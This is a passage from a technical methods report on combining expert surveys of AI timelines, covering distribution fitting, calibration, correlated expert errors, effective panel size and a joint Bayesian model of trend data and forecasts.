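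They do note two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may well have led them to give later dates.

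Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. A random half of the survey's respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers on high-level machine intelligence. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away, while the second group's median answer for the chance within 20 years was only 30%. After fitting curves to all the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

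Because people were randomly assigned, differences between them don't explain the gap, so the analyst should count it as error. If the two forms are equally credible, a rough estimate of the standard deviation is half the gap. On a log scale, this is ln(34/17)/2 = 0.35, or about 40% of the waiting time. The same calculation for tasks and occupations, where the 50% points were 24 and 93 years away, gives 0.68.

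(One can argue that full automation is simply a different milestone, in which case only the first figure applies. Adamczewski treats them as two framings of one question and gives them equal weight, which together with his other choices puts the median at 2073.)

### Recording when each expert answered

The AI Impacts survey dates from October 2023, so "twenty years" in its forecasts means October 2043. The journal article appeared in October 2025, and an analyst who used that date would treat the forecasts as two years newer than they are. METR added the Mythos result while the institute's survey was still open, so some of its respondents could have seen evidence that others could not.

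Forecasts can become outdated quickly. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart, but their medians for high-level machine intelligence differed by 13 years. The analyst should replace old answers with newer ones from the same panel if they exist, and otherwise give the old answers a larger variance. She should avoid shifting old answers to where she guesses they would be now, because that guess would probably come from the trend, which the model already contains.

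### Fitting a distribution to three dates

The median answers to the year question on high-level machine intelligence were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. We can treat these as one expert's forecast, although any single respondent may not have given all three.

A lognormal distribution assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time T is normal, so that the date for probability p is

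$$t_p = \exp(\mu + \sigma z_p)$$

where $z_p$ is the normal quantile, ±1.28 for 90% and 10%. A curve through the outer two answers has σ = ln(50/5)/2.56 = 0.90 and a median of √(5 × 50) = 15.8 years. That is four years too early. A lognormal always has the same ratio on both sides of its median, while this expert's ratios are 4 below (20/5) and 2.5 above (50/20).

The gamma distribution has the density

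$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}$$

with a shape k and a scale θ in years. Its quantiles have no simple formula, but a numerical search for the curve through 5 and 50 years gives k = 1.57 and θ = 15.4.

| | Stated | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 5 | 5 |
| 50% chance | 20 years | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| 90% chance | 50 years | 50 | 50 |
| 99% chance | not asked | 90 | 128 |
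| Standard deviation | not asked | 19 | 26 |

The gamma fits these answers much better. It also has a smaller standard deviation, so a model that weights each expert by the inverse of her variance would give the same three answers nearly twice the weight under the gamma.

But the gamma distribution is no safer as a general rule. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. For AI able to do half of all paid human tasks, the median answers for the lower quantile, the median and the upper quantile were 5, 10 and 28.5 years. The upper quantile is 2.85 times the median, while the median is only twice the lower quantile, so even a lognormal has too thin a late tail.

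Any distribution with two parameters can match two of three points and will generally miss the third. Which one it misses depends on the measure of fit. AI Impacts minimised the squared error in probability, and Adamczewski shows that this can sacrifice a 10% or 90% answer completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma made it 99.98%. In squared error that is a small miss, but it turns odds of 9 to 1 into thousands to one. He recommends minimising the log loss instead,

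$$-\sum_i \left[p_i \log \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $\hat p_i$ the fitted one. This penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

When Adamczewski averaged all the respondents, the choice of distribution and measure of fit made little difference. A joint model that uses each expert's own variance doesn't have the benefit of this averaging, so the individual fits need more care. A simple solution is a lognormal with different widths below and above the median, which for this expert are ln(4)/1.28 = 1.08 and ln(2.5)/1.28 = 0.71. The curve passes through all three answers, but its density jumps at the median. Its errors are also proportional to the waiting time, like those from uncertainty about the trend's future pace.

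Time that has already passed without the milestone should come out of the distribution. If F(t) is the fitted chance of arrival within t years and a years have gone by, the updated chance is

$$P(T \le t \mid T > a) = \frac{F(t)-F(a)}{1-F(a)}$$

For the gamma above, the three years since October 2023 remove 4.8% of the probability and move the median about one year later.

### "Never" and conditional answers

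Some experts don't expect a milestone to arrive at all, and surveys have often discarded their answers. In the 2012–13 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), 28 of 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the milestone would have a 90% chance of arriving. The reported median of 2075 leaves them out. Counting their answers as later than every stated year would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of the stated years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and also dropped it.

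In 2023, AI Impacts coded "never" answers as 100 million years, which kept those respondents in the data. But fitting a gamma curve can still remove their doubt, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. If a respondent gives a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and "never" for 90%, a gamma curve through the first two points implies that she is nearly certain of arrival within a few centuries, and missing the third answer adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

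The remedy is to separate whether from when:

$$F(t) = \pi\,G(t)$$

Here π is the probability that the milestone ever arrives, and G is the distribution of its arrival date if it does. This expert's π is between 50% and 90%, and a follow-up question could determine the exact value.

The same formula converts conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that agreement, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, around 2057. This is approximate because it multiplies one panel median by another. An analyst who has the individual answers should do the calculation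 separately for each expert. The superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 likewise becomes a 40% chance by 2047.

The remaining 20% mixes experts who expect AGI after 2100 with those who expect it never, and some of it presumably reflects a possible halt in AI development. The joint model should give a halt its own probability, but the analyst then has to avoid counting it twice for these experts. By contrast, the AI Impacts question on high-level machine intelligence asked respondents to assume no major disruption, so their 2047 forecast doesn't allow for one. The analyst can leave that forecast unadjusted until the model adds the shared risk.

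### From a stated interval to an error variance

An expert who gives 2031 and 2076 as her 10% and 90% dates is describing how uncertain she feels. Her error variance depends on how far forecasts like hers actually miss. Her stated uncertainty matches that variance only if she is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the truth.

If only a share h of them do, and errors are normal on the log scale, the analyst should multiply the stated width by

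$$c = \frac{z_{0.9}}{z_{(1+h)/2}}$$

If experts' 80% intervals contain the true outcome only 70% of the time, the analyst should widen them by a factor of 1.24 on a log scale. The factor is 1.52 for a hit rate of 60% and 1.90 for 50%. A factor of 1.5 turns an interval of 5 to 50 years around a median of 20 into one of 2.5 to 79 years. Widening makes both very early and very late arrival more likely, so the analyst should widen the interval before removing the time that has elapsed since the forecast.

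Nobody knows h for AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested each respondent's forecasting skill with four near-term yes-or-no questions, on topics such as self-driving cars, but four answers can't show whether an interval of several decades is the right width. Resolved short-range forecasts help somewhat, but experts who are well calibrated over one year could still be badly calibrated over twenty.

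The answers give two rough clues to how wide the distribution should be, one of which is the effect of wording. Combining both wording errors from above, 0.35 and 0.68, with the fitted lognormal width of 0.90 gives √(0.90² + 0.35² + 0.68²) = 1.18, which is about 30% wider.

The other clue comes from disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and the differences between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts of the institute's panel. Suppose every expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected variance between experts is σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever they share drops out of the differences. If this equals the variance s² that they state, then

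$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s^2}{1-\rho}$$

The stated intervals are about right if ρ = 0 but too narrow if ρ is positive, by a factor of 1.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.2 at ρ = 0.8. These factors are only a guide, because the finding covers all the panel's questions, many of which don't ask for a date. Still, they suggest that an analyst who believes the experts' errors are strongly correlated can't also accept their stated intervals as accurate.

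A factor between 1.3 and 2 seems defensible, and the analyst should report how the result changes across that range.

Widening an expert forecast doesn't correct a bias in it. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. If experts consistently predict dates that are too late, their forecasts need to be shifted earlier, but one period of fast progress is weak evidence of how far to shift them.

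### What the spread between experts leaves out

A large survey can look precise even when the experts disagree widely. With 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence, the confidence interval around the average curve is narrow, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to a convergence of views. On Adamczewski's combined measure of full automation, the middle half of the experts gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048.

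Neither width measures the error that the experts share. The experiment with question forms is a rare case where such an error became visible. Experts asked for probabilities tended to give later dates than they would have given if asked for years, and researchers could detect this only by comparing their answers with those of a second group that was asked for years. The analyst should therefore add a variance for wording once, to the panel as a whole. If she adds it to each expert separately, it will shrink towards zero as the panel grows.

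### Who is on the panel

Selection can also bias a whole panel in one direction. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of the 170 responses came from attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The overall median was 2040, but the four group medians average 2047. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences.

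Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which could matter if they know more about unreleased systems. Few respondents seem to have taken part because of strong prior interest, since only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive. The analyst can reweight the answers to match the invited population on traits like employer or region, but this can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who share those traits.

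Forecasting platforms choose their members even less deliberately. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and it notes that heads of AI companies have both the best view of coming systems and a reason to promote them. Metaculus gave 2033 and the institute's superforecasters gave 2047. Both groups have forecasting experience and were asked within about three months of each other, but their definitions differ, one date is conditional, and the groups formed in different ways, so the analyst can't tell how much of the 14-year gap comes from selection. She can keep the groups separate in the model and give each its own shared error, which stops the larger group from dominating the combined forecast just because it has more members.

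## Modelling and estimating correlation among experts

Once the analyst has each expert's answer as a date for the same milestone, with an error variance, they have to decide how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. If the experts are about equally accurate, the chosen correlation has little effect on the combined date, but it largely determines the width of the range around it.

### Winkler's covariance model

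Much later work on dependent experts builds on a model from Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). Each expert's date equals the true date θ plus an error, and the errors have a joint normal distribution:

$$x = \theta\,\mathbf{1} + e, \qquad e \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

Here x is the list of n forecasts, **1** is a column of n ones, and Σ is the *covariance matrix*. Its diagonal holds each expert's error variance $\sigma_i^2$, and its entry for experts i and j is $\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j$. The errors must average zero, so the analyst has to subtract any known bias first. For distant milestones, she can use the logarithm of the waiting time instead of the date.

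If she has no view of her own about θ, its probability given the forecasts is proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta\mathbf{1})^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\theta\mathbf{1})\right]$$

This peaks where the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means $\mathbf{1}^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\theta\mathbf{1}) = 0$. Solving for θ gives the combined date and its variance:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathbf{1}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x}{\mathbf{1}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

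The combined date is therefore a weighted average, with weights proportional to the inverse matrix times the vector of ones:

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

If all the correlations are zero, each expert's weight is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$.

Bates and Granger had already found these weights for two forecasts in 1969 by minimizing the variance of the combined error (reviewed in Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). At the minimum, every expert's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one expert's covariance were lower, moving weight to her would reduce the variance further.

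### Two experts and negative weights

With two experts, the second one's weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose Ann forecasts January 2032 with an error standard deviation of 4 years, and Ben forecasts January 2036 with one of 6 years.

| ρ | Ben's weight | Combined date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | March 2033 | 3.3 years |
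| 0.5 | 0.14 | July 2032 | 3.9 years |
| 0.67 | 0 | January 2032 | 4.0 years |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | January 2031 | 3.9 years |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | June 2029 | 3.5 years |
| 0.95 | −1.06 | October 2027 | 3.0 years |

Ben's weight turns negative when ρ exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 4/6. Above that point the combined date is earlier than either expert's forecast. This follows from the assumptions, though it looks like a mistake. If ρ were exactly 1, Ben's error would always be 1.5 times Ann's, so his forecast would be useful only for working out her error. His date is four years later than hers, so her forecast would have to be eight years too late and the true date would be January 2024.

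January 2024 has passed without the milestone, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Small mistakes in Σ matter a lot when ρ is high. If the analyst assumes ρ = 0.9 when it is really 0.7, her combined date has a standard deviation of 4.7 years rather than the 3.5 she reports, and she would have done better to ignore Ben. If she is right about ρ but the two experts are actually equally good, with a standard deviation of 5 years each, her weights give a standard deviation of 5.5 years, while a simple average gives 4.9.

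An analyst could hardly estimate ρ well enough to avoid this. A sample correlation of 0.8 from ten past questions has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. As ρ rises across that interval, Ben's weight falls from 0.22 to −1.1.

In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) trace negative weights to high positive correlations. They note that forecasters usually set such weights to zero, which has its merits but is not optimal. In the example, setting the negative weight to zero gives Ann all the weight. The combined forecast then has a standard deviation of 4 years if the analyst's variances are right, or 5 if the experts are equally good. It is reasonable to accept this loss of accuracy to avoid a date that neither expert believes.

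The problem also affects positive weights. According to *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, weighted averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice, and unstable weights are an important reason. *Combining Forecasts* notes that Winkler's formula is optimal only when the variances and covariances are known, and derives a different strategy for when they have to be estimated from past forecasts. Simple averages are hard to beat. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition, against much more complex methods.

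Those competitors had past data to learn from. An analyst of AI timelines has almost none, so she has even less reason to trust fine differences between weights. Equal weights, or weights based only on the experts' variances, are the sensible default. But she still needs Σ to estimate the uncertainty of a simple average, which is much greater when the forecasts are correlated than when they are independent.

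### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts all have the same error variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. By symmetry each expert gets a weight of 1/n. The variance of the average adds n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding experts to the panel averages out the errors particular to each one but doesn't reduce the error they share, which has variance ρσ².

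An average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of experts*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

At a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, a hundred experts are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. No panel can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent experts, because the variance of its average forecast never falls below ρσ², where σ is each expert's standard deviation. If σ is 10 years, the average of a hundred forecasts has a standard deviation of 5.5 years at ρ = 0.3, compared with 1 year if the forecasts were independent. Ten experts with the same correlation would give 6.1 years. Even a correlation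 of 0.05 would make the 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts survey equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". With positive dependence, the value of each additional source to a decision maker can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise shows that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, with k no greater than m, and gives exact values of k for some cases and bounds for others.

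(Ann and Ben seem to be an exception, since their combined standard deviation falls again when ρ rises above 0.67. That gain comes from subtracting one forecast from the other, and it is available only to an analyst who knows Σ very accurately.)

For a milestone by a fixed date, where the forecasts are probabilities, Kahn derives the same effective number in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*. His model works with log odds and treats the experts as *exchangeable*, meaning that the analyst has no information that distinguishes them. The combined log odds equal the starting log odds plus a weighted sum of how far each expert has moved from there. Each expert's weight is

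$$w = \frac{\kappa}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where κ is 1 for well-calibrated experts and less than 1 for overconfident ones.

Kahn's formula also covers experts whose evidence partly overlaps. At ρ = 0.5, three well-calibrated experts count as 1.5 independent ones. A reader who starts at 50% and hears 70% from each of them should move to 78%, compared with 70% at ρ = 1 and 93% at ρ = 0.

Kahn also simulated panels of up to ten experts to compare ways of combining their forecasts. Treating the experts as independent worked well when they were, but this method's scores fell steeply as ρ and panel size increased. A simple average of the probabilities was clearly worse than his model at low ρ and about as good at ρ = 0.5. The simulated experts followed the model's assumptions, so the simulation doesn't test how well the model describes real experts. It does suggest that an analyst who believes her experts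 are strongly correlated loses little by averaging their probabilities.

### Groups of experts

A panel of 20 experts has 190 pairs, and nobody can judge 190 correlations separately. Choosing them one at a time can also produce an impossible correlation matrix. If the correlation ρ is 0.9 between Ann and Ben and also between Ben and Carla, it must be at least 0.62 between Ann and Carla. Using a single ρ for every pair avoids these problems, but it treats two colleagues who share a model the same way as two strangers.

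A model with groups lies between these extremes. One simple version splits the error of expert i in group g into three independent parts:

$$e_{ig} = c + h_g + u_{ig}$$

Everyone shares c, the members of a group share $h_g$, and $u_{ig}$ belongs to the individual. If the three parts have variances C, H and U, two experts in the same group have a correlation of (C + H)/(C + H + U), and two experts in different groups have a correlation of C/(C + H + U). With G groups of m experts each, the variance of the average is

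$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = C + \frac{H}{G} + \frac{U}{Gm}$$

If the correlation between experts' forecasts is 0.6 within groups and 0.2 between them, thirty experts in three groups of ten are equivalent to 2.88 independent experts. Doubling the size of every group raises this by only 2%, to 2.94, while adding a fourth group of ten raises it to 3.23. Finding experts who think differently is therefore more useful than asking more who think alike.

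Group sizes also matter. If the thirty experts form groups of 24, 3 and 3, a simple average over people is as informative as 2.1 independent experts. Averaging within each group and then across the groups raises this to 2.7.

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, propose using the *probabilistic Delphi method* to group experts who give similar reasons for their estimates. In this method, each expert privately gives a median and a range, with written reasons. The organizers then share all the answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. In a panel on AI timelines, one group might expect AI to speed up its own development, and another might expect a shortage of computing power to slow it down.

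In the hierarchical model, each expert's median varies around the centre of their group, and the group centres vary around an overall centre. The analyst's priors for these two kinds of variation set the initial correlations within and between groups, which the data can then update. The widths of the experts' ranges are modelled in the same way.

They tried it on an older study in which 11 experts had answered 11 questions about erosion in dams, all with known answers. Without written reasons to use, they grouped the experts by profession into seven consultants, two utility engineers and two academics. They measured accuracy by the average log score, which is higher when a forecast gives more probability density to the true value. The individual experts scored between −8.14 and −2.78, an equal-weight average of their distributions scored −1.70, and the hierarchical model scored −0.68.

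This is a large improvement, but the groups may explain little of it. All the experts were overconfident, and the model produced much wider ranges than they did. When Wilson and colleagues applied the model without any groups to 45 expert studies, it still outscored equal weighting.

The analyst also has to add the shared error c to the model before using it for timelines. Wilson and colleagues interpret the model's result as the distribution of views in the population of experts. Its variance doesn't shrink to zero as the panel grows, which is an advantage over treating experts as independent. But if the whole population is wrong in the same direction, the analyst can't detect this error from the groups.

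### Who reads whose forecasts

Experts' influence on one another depends on who reads whom. Fernandes's *Combining Combined Forecasts* models this as a network in which each expert reports the average of her original forecast and those she has seen. An analyst who doesn't know about these exchanges then averages the reports.

Suppose three experts start with forecasts of 1, 3 and 5, which average 3, and each then reports the average of their own forecast and any others they see. If the expert at 5 exchanges forecasts with the other two, who do not see each other's, the reports are 3, 4 and 3, and their average rises to 3.33. If the expert at 1 is instead the one who exchanges forecasts with both others, the average falls to 2.67.

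This arrangement is a *star network*, and it gives the central expert too much influence. With ten experts, her original forecast gets 46% of the weight in the final average and each of the others gets 6%. If the original errors are independent, the ten reports are only as informative as 4.1 independent experts, and making the star larger doesn't help, because the central weight approaches one half. If the original errors have a correlation of 0.3, the ten reports are as informative as 2.1 independent experts, compared with 2.7 if the experts had not communicated.

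By contrast, communication does not distort the average in a *regular network*, where everyone exchanges forecasts with the same number of people, because every original forecast still gets the same total weight. Fernandes shows that regular networks distort the average least among connected networks, and that stars distort it most among sparse ones. The distortion depends mainly on how unequal the experts' numbers of contacts are. A few forecasters of AI timelines have very large audiences, so the field probably looks more like a star than a regular network.

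Regular networks also show why the effective number of experts can mislead on its own. If everyone reads everyone, all the reports are identical and ρ is 1, so the panel counts as one expert, but that expert is as accurate as the whole panel combined. The analyst therefore has to use the error variance of the forecasts she receives. Combining the correlation after discussion with the variance from before it would greatly overstate the uncertainty of the result.

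Real experts usually give their own view more weight than Fernandes assumes, which weakens the effect. The easiest remedy is to collect experts' forecasts before they see anyone else's, as in the first round of a Delphi study. For published forecasts, the analyst can check whom each author cites and give less weight to authors whose views she would otherwise count several times.

### Copulas and large shared errors

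A joint normal distribution describes dependence with correlations alone. A *copula* is a more general function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution:

$$F(e_1, \dots, e_n) = K\big(F_1(e_1), \dots, F_n(e_n)\big)$$

Each $F_i$ describes one expert's errors, and K describes how the experts' errors depend on one another. As *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions* (1996) explains, this separates the judgment about each expert from the judgment about dependence. An analyst can then give one expert's errors a long late tail and another's a symmetrical distribution, and still model the dependence between them.

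The choice of copula K matters most for large errors. With a normal copula and ρ = 0.5, if one expert's error is among the worst 1% on the late side, there is a 13% chance that a second expert's error is too. This chance falls towards zero as the errors become more extreme, so the worst errors are nearly independent. With a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same ρ, the chance never falls below about 25%.

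For AI timelines the second pattern is more plausible, since an event that makes one forecaster wrong by decades, such as a long halt in training, would probably make the others wrong too. But if the analyst gives a halt its own probability, she can use the simpler normal model for the remaining errors. Estimating the tail of a copula from data would require many more large errors than anyone has recorded.

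### What the forecasts reveal about ρ

The milestone in question hasn't arrived yet, so the analyst can't calculate ρ from the experts' errors on it. The spread of their forecasts doesn't reveal it either, since the variance between experts depends on σ as well as ρ:

$$s_b^2 = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Having more experts makes the estimate of $s_b$ more precise without doing anything to separate σ from ρ.

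Evidence about σ from other sources makes it possible to estimate ρ. If similar experts typically miss by 10 years and this panel's dates differ by only 4, then 1 − ρ is (4/10)² = 0.16 and ρ is 0.84, so the panel's close agreement is a sign of shared error.

### Past errors on related questions

Questions that have already resolved reveal how far the panel missed as a whole, not only how far its members disagreed. Let $M^2$ be the average squared error of the panel's mean forecast over several questions. If the panel has no consistent bias, M² estimates $\rho\sigma^2 + s_b^2/n$, so

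$$\hat\rho = \frac{M^2 - s_b^2/n}{M^2 - s_b^2/n + s_b^2}$$

Suppose 20 experts forecast the dates of eight milestones, the panel's mean typically missed by 5 months, and the experts differed by a standard deviation of 6 months. The estimated correlation ρ is then 0.39. With only eight questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.71. A panel of 2,000 experts would hardly narrow it, because the number of questions limits the estimate's precision.

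Even this interval is too narrow if the eight milestones fell in the same year, because one surprise may have affected them all. Data from a single period also can't distinguish correlation among experts from a consistent bias.

Using short-term questions to estimate the correlation on long-term ones is harder still. Much of an expert's error over six months comes from how she reads present evidence, which varies between experts, but over twenty years more of it comes from unforeseeable events that affect every expert's error. The correlation is therefore probably higher on long-term questions, though nobody has measured by how much.

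### The evidence that experts cite

*Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. A simplified version turns a list of sources into a correlation. Suppose expert 1 averages $k_1$ equally reliable and independent pieces of evidence, expert 2 averages $k_2$, and s of the pieces are the same. The correlation between their errors is then

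$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}}$$

If Ann cites five pieces of evidence, Ben cites four, and they have two in common, ρ is 0.45. This method is easier to check than a guess because two people can code the experts' written reasons separately and compare results.

Coding the evidence that experts cite can find overlap they acknowledge, but it misses whatever they don't mention, such as shared training or a mentor's opinion. Some of the reasons they do mention may have had little influence on their forecasts. Coding also leaves out future events that would make all the experts wrong. A correlation estimated from cited evidence is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

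The coder also has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence. Two experts who cite different METR results may seem to rely on different evidence, even though the same tasks and methods produced both results. This problem could be common. In Costa's audit, which has data up to August 12, 2026, 52 of the 71 quantitative results on AI progress (73.2%) came from one METR programme. The other 19 came from 15 other sources.

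Costa summarizes this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the sources' squared shares. The index is 0.542 and its inverse is 1.85, so the 16 sources were as concentrated as 1.85 sources of equal size. An average of all 71 results is also equivalent to an average of 1.85 independent results if results from the same source have identical errors and different sources have unrelated errors. Both assumptions are extreme. METR's measurements of different models don't all have the same error, and different sources may share errors, for example because they test the same models.

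The audit counts measurements, not experts, so 1.85 is not the effective number of any panel. An expert can also rely on things that no benchmark measures. The figures come from a single-author preprint with a hand-picked set of AI systems, and Costa limits the percentages to the audit itself. They still give a coder good reason to record all METR horizons as one source. (How strongly the experts' errors are correlated with the trend's own error is a separate question, which the joint model has to answer.)

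### Grouping by institution

It is easier to record where forecasters work than why they chose their dates. If forecasters at the same organization give more similar dates than forecasters at different organizations, the analyst can estimate how much of the variation is associated with institutions. In the three-part model, the forecasts identify H and U.

Institutional data can't identify C, because an error everyone shares moves all the dates equally. The data can show that colleagues are more alike than strangers, but not whether two strangers have a correlation of 0.1 or 0.7. With only three or four institutions, H is uncertain as well.

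It can also be unclear which group an expert belongs to. The Planned Obsolescence blog's author now works at METR, and people at different organizations may read the same few forecasters. Grouping experts by their written reasons captures some of these links, but people who expect AI soon tend to give similar reasons. The groups may therefore partly reflect the forecasts themselves, which makes H look larger than it is.

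### A prior on ρ

Since none of these methods can determine ρ, the analyst should give it a probability distribution and carry that distribution through the model. She can begin with her own judgment. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested different ways of asking people for correlations. Direct judgments varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of questions, and averaging one person's estimates from several methods could give a better estimate.

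One way to estimate the correlation between two experts, Ann and Ben, is to combine a direct guess with the answer to a conditional question: if Ann's date were five years too late, how late would the analyst expect Ben's to be? For experts with the same σ, an answer of three years implies ρ = 0.6. These estimates are still opinions, and averaging them doesn't remove a misconception they share.

The factor c by which she widens the experts' stated ranges also restricts ρ. If the experts differ from one another about as much as their own stated uncertainty, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, then

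$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{c^2}$$

Factors between 1.3 and 2 therefore imply correlations between 0.41 and 0.75.

For 20 experts whose dates differ by a standard deviation of 10 years, the results are:

| Widening factor | ρ | Effective number | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 8.6 years |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 11.4 years |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 17.5 years |

If the analyst considers the three rows equally likely, she should average their variances, which gives a standard deviation of 13 years. Using only the middle row would give 11.4 years. The first figure is larger because, for a given spread between experts, the shared variance is $s_b^2\,\rho/(1-\rho)$, which grows increasingly fast as ρ approaches 1.

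For the same reason, a uniform prior on ρ between 0 and 1 is a poor way to express ignorance. It puts so much probability near 1 that the expected variance is infinite. A beta distribution with parameters a and b avoids this if b is greater than 1, because the average of ρ/(1 − ρ) is then a/(b − 1). With both parameters equal to 4, ρ has a mean of 0.5 and a 90% range of about 0.23 to 0.77, and the standard deviation in the example is 11.8 years. The analyst can use such a prior when she has no better information, but she should also report the result at both ends of the 90% range.

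## Joining the trend and the forecasts in one model

The analyst now has a crossing date with its variance, and a set of expert dates with a covariance matrix. A joint model uses the whole series of measurements along with the expert forecasts to estimate the series' future path. She could instead treat the trend as one more expert and apply Winkler's formula, but that would date one milestone without estimating the pace of progress before or after it, and she would still have to decide how the trend's error is related to the experts' errors.

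### A forecast as an observation of the future

Davydenko and Fildes (2012) built such a model in *A Joint Bayesian Forecasting Model of Judgment and Observed Data* for organizations whose experts forecast only occasionally, often giving a total for a whole year. Planners need weekly or monthly figures and need to revise them when new data arrive.

The model starts with an equation for the series. In the simplest version, the value y changes by a constant drift δ plus random noise in each period:

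$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \delta + \eta_t$$

This equation applies to both past and future periods. If T is the present, the values up to $y_T$ are data, and the later values are unknowns, like δ.

A second equation treats the expert's forecast f for the period h steps ahead as a noisy reading of the value that will in fact occur:

$$f = y_{T+h} + e, \qquad e \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The model treats a forecast as the true future value plus an error, just as a thermometer reading is the true temperature plus an error. The analyst has to supply τ, either from the expert's own statement or from earlier forecasts with known outcomes.

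Bayes' rule then gives one posterior for the future values and the parameters ψ (the drift and the size of the noise) together:

$$p(y_{\text{future}}, \psi \mid y_{\text{past}}, f) \;\propto\; p(f \mid y_{\text{future}})\; p(y_{\text{future}} \mid \psi, y_{\text{past}})\; p(\psi \mid y_{\text{past}})$$

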